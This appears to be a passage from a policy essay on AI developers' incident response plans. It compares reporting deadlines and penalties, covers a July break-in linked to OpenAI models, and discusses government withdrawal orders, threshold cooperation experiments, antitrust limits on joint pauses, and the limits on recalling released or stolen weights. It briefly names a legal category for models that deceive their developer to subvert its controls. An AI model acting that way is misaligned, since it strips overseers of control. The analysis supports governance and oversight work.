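| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
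| Rewriting the plan | Allowed, with reasons published within 30 days | Allowed, with reasons published within 30 days | Allowed, if the framework stays state-of-the-art |

The penalties would affect a large company very differently. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The highest European fine would equal about 11 days of its sales. Delaying an important model for two months might cost more than that, so a company that considered only the fine could decide to pay it. An order to withdraw the model would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

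### How the rules would have applied in July

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day, before the deadlines these rules would have set. If the incident was reportable, the deadline would have been 23 July under New York's rule (had it been in force), 25 July under the EU's Code and 4 August in California.

But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't address slow discovery, which was OpenAI's main problem. New York's wording is slightly better because the deadline can start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even without a formal conclusion.

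It is also unclear whether the American laws would have required a report. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. It could qualify only under a category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It fits the European category for cyberattacks far more easily.

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A stricter duty to report would help only if somebody could act on the information. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety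 unit.

### The White House accord and the June order

The US federal government relies more on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the accord is not limited to future systems.

On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so at first the auditors may have little to check except each company's own rules.

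Whether the auditors can hold a company to its plan depends largely on what they can do when they disagree with the company. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators of AI can inspect and warn but cannot stop a developer's work. They propose three steps. The developer would first publish who has the power to stop its work and whether anyone has used or tested that power. It would then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop the work, and a law would eventually make the arrangement permanent.

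The contract is probably the most interesting of these steps for response plans. A company can sign one without waiting for a new law, and if the terms require the other party's consent to cancel, the contract would turn a published promise into a pre-commitment that the company cannot cancel alone. The outsider would also need protection, since an auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to avoid stopping the company.

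The government can also act without relying on a developer's promises. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls are meant to restrict what foreigners can obtain, but the order also took the models out of use in the United States.

An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

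The June order showed that a government can get a model off the market. But a response plan also needs a known trigger and a condition for standing down, and outsiders could see neither. A developer cannot prepare well for an order without knowing its grounds. It can at least draft a notice to customers and identify those that would be in danger if the model suddenly became unavailable, such as those using it to defend a power grid.

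### Why rivals find it hard to stop together

An order to one company does not stop the others, and a company that stops alone may fear being overtaken. In September 2026, several rivals expressed support for Amodei's call for a slower pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators permanent access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. None of these statements included a date for a pause.

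The climate experiments that Mengesha compares with AI development help explain this reluctance. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could suggest a target and announce how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

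Most groups reached the threshold when players knew it was 150 chips. When players knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, groups usually gave fewer than 100, so they were certain to lose the money. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, did much less damage to cooperation.

The difference arises because a chip is worth less to the player who gives it when the threshold is uncertain. In a group that has exactly reached a known threshold, a player who holds back a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, giving the chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, or €0.20 with the payment from the pool, so the player saves money by keeping the chip. But the chip is worth €2 to the whole group, twice its cost, so everyone would be better off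 if all the players gave.

A narrower range can reverse this. If the threshold lies within a range of *w* chips, one more chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it, which exceeds €1 only when *w* is below about 16. In a 2014 follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. Slightly better science might therefore achieve nothing, but a little more improvement could narrow the range past the line and make cooperation much easier.

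The comparison with AI developers is reasonable, but the game differs from their industry in several ways, and most of the differences make cooperation harder for developers:

- Contributions in the game added up, so a generous player could make up for a mean one. Careful work at four AI companies may not make up for a dangerous model at a fifth.
- No player gained customers when another player contributed. A developer may gain them when a rival pauses.
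- Every player suffered the same loss. A developer may escape much of the harm that it causes, as Hugging Face's experience in July suggests.
- The students made one decision for small stakes. Developers watch each other's releases for years, so they can reward cooperation and respond to broken promises.

The experiments give some reason for hope, because companies need not agree on how bad a catastrophe would be as long as they agree on the point at which to act. Where no natural threshold is known, a government could create one by setting a test result at which every company must stop or face a large penalty. The penalty could make stopping worthwhile even if the threshold didn't match the true danger point. But the threshold has to be measurable, so for unforeseen capabilities it would have to be something more general, such as the amount of computing power used or the failure of a safety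 assumption.

Publishing response plans alone would probably not be enough, since players in the uncertain groups were also able to announce their intentions and still failed.

### Antitrust law and joint pauses

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A company may pause on its own, even after seeing a rival pause, but two companies that agree to pause take a legal risk.

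On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Those statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, especially as the most concrete promises concerned access for evaluators, not product delays. But even a weak suit can make lawyers reluctant to let executives talk to each other, and it would be hard to get the lawyers' permission during a crisis.

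Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks. Altman had replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Both Amodei and Altman have a point, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can usually warn each other about an attack without discussing prices or release dates. In 2014, American regulators said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint pause is more difficult because it would directly restrict the supply of a product, and established companies could use it to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. A broad antitrust exemption would make such abuse harder to punish.

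The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Cold War law, offers a possible compromise. It allows the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, and gives those that follow its terms a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could draft a similar agreement for an AI emergency and keep it ready, as Cold War officials did with emergency orders for the President to sign. It could limit the companies' talks to safety, require officials to attend and end any joint pause on a fixed date unless the government renewed it. Lawyers would first have to settle whether an AI emergency falls within the Act.

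### What a plan cannot reach

Even a joint pause by every American developer would leave some models running. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't take the copies back. Accordingly, the EU's Code requires signatories to protect a model against theft only until they securely delete the weights or make them available for download, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the safety chapter. The Code can also require a developer to "withdraw" or "recall" a model, but once others have downloaded it, the developer can do little more than remove the original link.

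A stolen copy is similar, except that its holder may be hiding it. The developer can warn cloud providers and help them recognise the model, but it has no right to search their computers, and the providers have no power over computers they don't run. For openly released models, the most important decision in a response plan therefore comes before release, while the developer can still withhold the model.

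Foreign rivals limit what a pause can achieve. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, the pause delays the arrival of the new ability by only four months. In the last two months, the pause still keeps the developer's own model from adding to the danger. The four-month delay could be valuable if governments and companies use it to repair vulnerable systems.

Amodei thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development, and that stronger global agreements are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked each other before. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than training runs. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or running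 an online shop. Inspectors would need access to the company's records or to the chips themselves, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to that.

### What a developer can promise alone

The table separates the actions that a developer can promise by itself from those that depend on others.

| Action | Can the developer promise it alone? | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run or internal test | Yes | Nobody, if it controls the computers |
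| Delay a release or withdraw an online model | Yes | Nobody |
| Report an incident and warn those affected | Yes | Authorities and companies able to respond |
| Keep a costly promise that leaders later want to drop | Only in part | A contract partner, court or regulator with power over the decision |
| Shut down a copy on other people's computers | No | Cloud providers, and often police or courts |
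| Hold an industry-wide pause | No | Competitors, with legal protection or a government order |
| Stop a foreign or openly released model | No | Other governments, and for downloaded copies perhaps nobody can |

A developer can put the first three actions into its plan as firm instructions with deadlines. For the others, the plan should name the organisation the developer depends on, state whether that organisation has agreed to help, and give the date of their last joint rehearsal. If no one has agreed, staff need instructions in case the request fails. For a copied model, they might warn the likely targets and help them strengthen their defences, which the developer can start doing without anyone's permission.
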